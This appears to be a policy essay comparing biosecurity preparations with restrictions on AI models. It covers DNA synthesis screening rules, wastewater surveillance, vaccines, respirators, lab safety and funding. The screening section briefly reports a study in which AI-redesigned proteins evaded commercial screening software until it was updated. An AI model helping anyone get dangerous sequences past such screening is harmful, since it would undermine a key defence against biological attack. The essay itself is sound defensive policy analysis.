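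Many large gene synthesis suppliers voluntarily screen orders. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) reports that members of their trade association, which represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, commit to a shared screening procedure. Yet *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers had publicly identifiable screening.

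Both findings can be true, because a few large companies make most of the DNA, and some small ones may screen without announcing it. Zakaria and colleagues add that many providers in poorer countries don't screen because their governments have never considered the subject. These providers seldom object to screening, so free software and practical help might persuade many of them to start.

Screening software also has to be updated as AI improves. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that most commercial screening programs missed. The team worked with the makers to update the programs, and the new versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

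The Microsoft team tested the redesigned proteins only on computers and never made them, although the Atlantic Council describes them as having kept their function. The study therefore found a gap in the screening software but did not show that anything that got through would have been harmful. It also showed that the software's makers can fix a gap once somebody finds it, and they will need to keep doing so.

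Supporters of screening acknowledge its limits. Writing for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on screening, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances have made current methods insufficient as a standalone safeguard. They add that screening could one day prove less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then be willing to give it a lower priority.

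By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would be a big improvement, but much would still depend on other defences.

Screening DNA synthesis orders has a modest cost. Franz and colleagues cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a roughly similar result in the United States. Any such estimate depends on how often people would attempt an attack, which is also the weakest number in Righetti's model. The costs are more certain because several good screening programs are free. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on DNA synthesis security, so a small amount of extra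 funding could make a large difference.

### Who has to screen

These were the main rules and proposals in Washington, London and Brussels:

| Place | Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy of 5 November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science money must buy from certified suppliers |
| United States | Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | None unless Congress passes them |
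| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Asks suppliers and customers to take part but doesn't require it |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Would create duties for suppliers if the European Parliament and member states adopt it |

The new American policy is much stronger than the one it replaced. NTI explains that certified suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's laboratory. New machines must not run jobs that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

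A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage, mostly welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected the policy to make misuse harder but also create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories, beyond encouraging manufacturers to buy them back or replace them.

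The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. The May 2025 executive order had also asked for a strategy for them, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The policy only encourages wider screening, so a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for it and can undercut competitors that do.

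Congress could close this gap, and doing so has unusually broad support. In June 2026 AI companies, biologists and DNA suppliers asked legislators in an open letter to require screening for synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the letter's proposed duties would apply to DNA companies, not AI models. AI companies therefore have an interest in this solution, but the DNA companies that signed would have to carry out those duties themselves.

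The two American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants a combined version that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers and requires a review of the rules every two years.

American rules could also affect suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. This is most likely to work for companies that export. A supplier that sells only in its own country would still need a local rule or some other reason to screen.

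### Whether screening could replace limits on models

Screening DNA orders is clearly less burdensome than limiting language models. It doesn't restrict what students can ask, and a virologist can show a supplier the institutional affiliation and research plan she already has.

Comparing how well the two measures work is harder because they stop different attacks. Screening would not have stopped the anthrax letters, since the attacker already had the bacteria, and it would not have affected the physician in Gujarat accused of trying to extract a toxin from a plant. It also would not stop a well-equipped state, which can make its own DNA.

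Screening is much more relevant to the scenario that most worries AI companies, in which someone with little support makes a pandemic virus. Even with good advice, that person needs physical material, so screening could stop someone who already has a full explanation from a textbook or an open-weight model. Unlike a filter on a single model, screening protects against help from any model.

If every supplier screened well, a broad block on virology questions would be hard to defend as the least burdensome measure. Some suppliers still don't screen, so a company can reasonably say that the milder alternative isn't fully available. A government has less of an excuse, because it could make screening mandatory.

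Some model safeguards would still be necessary even with screening. Monrad and colleagues warn that as AI agents become more capable, many current screening methods may no longer be adequate unless they are improved further. A narrow restriction that stops models from helping people evade screening would protect it and interfere with almost no ordinary biology.

### Finding an outbreak early

Screening is meant to prevent an attack, and the other defences limit the damage if one happens. The earlier health officials notice an outbreak, the fewer people they have to test, treat or isolate.

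Doctors are usually the first to notice an outbreak, when several patients have the same unexplained illness. But a standard test looks for a particular pathogen and can miss a new one. Hospitals can instead sequence all the genetic material in a patient's sample and look for anything unexpected. Sequencing is slower to interpret and more expensive than a routine test, so it makes most sense for very sick patients whose other tests have found nothing.

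Wastewater can reveal an infection before anyone sees a doctor. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage. Health officials offered a vaccine booster to all children in the city aged one to nine, and nobody there is known to have been paralysed. In New York State the same year, health officials learned of the virus only after it had paralysed a man. Scientists then tested stored wastewater and found that the virus had been there for months.

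The American wastewater network started in 2020 and grew to more than 1,000 sites, covering well over 100 million people. It cost about $125 million a year, or roughly a dollar for each person covered. Most of its tests detect only pathogens on a list, so they would miss a completely new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in the sewage could detect a new virus, but the virus would make up a tiny fraction of that material, so finding it requires much more sequencing and careful analysis. This method also works better for viruses that people shed in large amounts.

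The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the network's funding to about $25 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the country's system is "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat. More sampling would solve only part of this problem. London benefited from its polio warning because officials had a vaccine and a plan to use it.

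### Vaccines and drugs

In 2020, Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. A 2024 modelling study by Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated that meeting this goal for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths, if manufacturers had also been able to supply the doses.

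The 100-day goal is ambitious, since COVID-19 was a relatively favourable case. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which viral protein to target. They still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of work. A country can improve its chances by testing prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses in advance and keeping factories ready, but it must pay for capacity that may sit idle for years.

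AI should help with parts of this preparation. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) lists interpreting a new virus, developing a vaccine or treatment, and producing it faster among the likely benefits. Clinical trials and manufacturing will still take time.

Public funding for vaccines has been unreliable. The United States spent more than $10 billion on COVID-19 vaccines, but in August 2025 its health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The COVID-19 vaccines that were developed fastest used mRNA. Other countries and private companies can continue the work, though few can spend as much.

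Antiviral drugs have the advantage that doctors can give them to people who are already ill. Some also work against several related viruses, so governments can stockpile them before they know which one will cause the next pandemic. Few drugs are this broad so far, and a stockpile expires if nobody uses it.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Physical barriers can help before anyone has identified the disease. An N95 respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95% of test particles. Reusable rubber versions last for years if their owners replace the filters. They protect workers well enough to keep hospitals, power stations and food deliveries running during an airborne outbreak, provided the workers have them at the start and know how to wear them.

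In March 2020 the American national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The government had used much of its supply during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not properly replaced it.

As a rough example, giving 50 million essential workers a $40 reusable respirator would cost $2 billion, or $200 million a year if the respirators lasted ten years. Storage, training and spare filters would cost extra. At the value per life that Righetti used and a 2% annual chance of a pandemic, the purchase would be worthwhile if it saved about 1,140 lives per pandemic, a small fraction of the more than one million Americans who died of COVID-19.

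Cleaner indoor air protects people who aren't wearing a mask. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air or use ultraviolet light to disable microbes. In a Peruvian hospital, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis and HIV ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals breathing untreated air became infected with tuberculosis, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were running near the ward's ceiling.

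Results in everyday settings are less clear. In a randomised trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, ultraviolet devices produced no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections on the trial's main measure. People also infect each other at close range and in rooms without the equipment, so air cleaning in one part of a building may have little effect. Governments need larger trials before they refit most public buildings.

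A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars, but improving the air in a whole country's schools, hospitals and offices would cost billions. In 2023, an American engineering society published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but it is voluntary unless governments include it in their building codes. If the equipment works, it would also reduce colds and influenza every winter, which would make it much easier to justify than a stockpile that might never be used.

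These measures defend against diseases that spread through the air. None of them would do much against an attack on food or water, or one that poisons people directly.

### Safer laboratories

Laboratory safety prevents some outbreaks from starting. In 2019 a factory making an animal vaccine in Lanzhou, China, released bacteria through its exhaust after using expired disinfectant, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive for brucellosis. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

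GovAI expects AI to make biological work faster and more common, which could lead to more accidents even if nobody intends harm. It recommends safety certificates for users of high-risk models and a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI. It wants insurers, investors and research funders to consider safety standards before they provide money. It also proposes containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules for when an experiment must stop until a person has reviewed it.

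These measures would be relatively cheap and wouldn't restrict what anyone may learn. A register would work only if people could report mistakes without losing their jobs or grants. A careful attacker might follow every safety rule, and GovAI, which calls biosafety the foundation of a layered defence, warns against treating it as a substitute for measures against deliberate catastrophes.

### Time, evasion and money

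The most common objection to relying on preparation is that it takes too long. Even the American DNA policy will take 340 days to take full effect, and vaccine factories and building renovations take years. If models become much better at helping attackers next spring, a clean-air programme that finishes in 2035 will do little to protect people in the meantime.

Supporters can reply that many defences don't have to keep pace with each new model. A respirator filters particles the same way whichever model an attacker used. A government could also buy respirators or expand hospital sequencing within a year or two. The reply is weaker for vaccines and drugs, which developers may have to tailor to whatever an attacker produces.

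An attacker can also look for a threat that existing defences miss. HIV spread for years before doctors recognised it, partly because people can carry it for a long time without symptoms. Wastewater sequencing might detect such an infection sooner, but respirators would not help against one that doesn't spread through the air.

No single defence covers every threat, so it makes sense to have several. Getting past all of them would take more skill than getting past one, and an attacker would have few ways to find out whether a plan would work. Preparation is therefore likely to help most against the inexperienced attackers whom AI might assist, and least against a state that can study its enemy's defences.

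Guerra argues that rapid response might discourage an attack, and the Belfer Center treats the ability to identify an attacker as a further deterrent. A government that wants a military advantage may well give up on a weapon that would fail and provoke retaliation. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive is harder to deter. Nobody has good evidence on how many attackers either approach would deter.

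The most serious problem is funding. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. Congress never provided close to that amount, even though COVID-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day at the time. It also hasn't provided the $10 billion a year that the Apollo Program for Biodefense called for.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that preparation requires Congress, several agencies, hospitals and local officials to work together, which American government does badly. A restriction on AI companies needs only the executive branch and puts most of the burden on the companies. They still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, because a country that relied on restrictions would be very vulnerable if someone found a cheaper way to train models.

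Whether this failure justifies restricting models depends on who imposes the restriction. Anthropic can't build a national wastewater network or refill a government stockpile, so those alternatives are unavailable to it. A government that refuses to pay for them is responsible for their absence. It may need a temporary restriction while it catches up, but its own neglect should not permanently justify limiting what people can learn.

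### Restriction as a way to buy time

Esvelt proposes a strategy that uses both approaches. He published *Delay, Detect, Defend* in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its main proposals don't mention chatbot filters. Most of the delay would come from controls on experiments and DNA. He wants an international ban on experiments meant to identify viruses that could cause a pandemic, liability for laboratories whose work leads to a catastrophe, and universal DNA screening.

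He favours detection by sequencing that can find any unusual pathogen, including one that spreads silently. His proposed defences rely on protective equipment for essential workers, germicidal lights and supply chains that can survive a severe outbreak. He gives vaccines a smaller role because a fast-moving virus could infect much of the world before manufacturers made enough doses, even if they met the 100-day goal.

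Esvelt and the supporters of open knowledge agree about most of these defences but disagree about whether scientists should look for new pandemic viruses. Supporters of such research think it helps vaccine developers know what to prepare for. Esvelt's objection, which is strongest for knowledge that does not exist yet, is that publishing a list of viruses capable of causing a pandemic would give thousands of people a weapon long before everyone had a vaccine.

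The nine measures in RAND's August report range from managing information access to detecting early signs of misuse, according to Axios. The policy framework Anthropic proposed to governments in June is similar, with one part on developers' duties and another on society's preparations.

Restricting language models conflicts with preparing for biological threats when it keeps a vaccine team from using the best model, because this delays the defences that the restriction was meant to give people time to build. The two can also compete for political attention, because a government that has announced a ban may think it has dealt with the problem. They compete less for money, because AI companies pay for their own filters.

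The delay a restriction provides is useful only for work that can be finished before the delay ends. A few months may be enough to update screening software or to check whether existing drugs work against a new threat. A government could also use that time to receive the last of a respirator order it has already placed. But a few months is far too short to build a vaccine factory from scratch. Anyone who defends a restriction as a way to gain time should therefore be able to say what preparation is under way, who is paying for it and when it will be ready.
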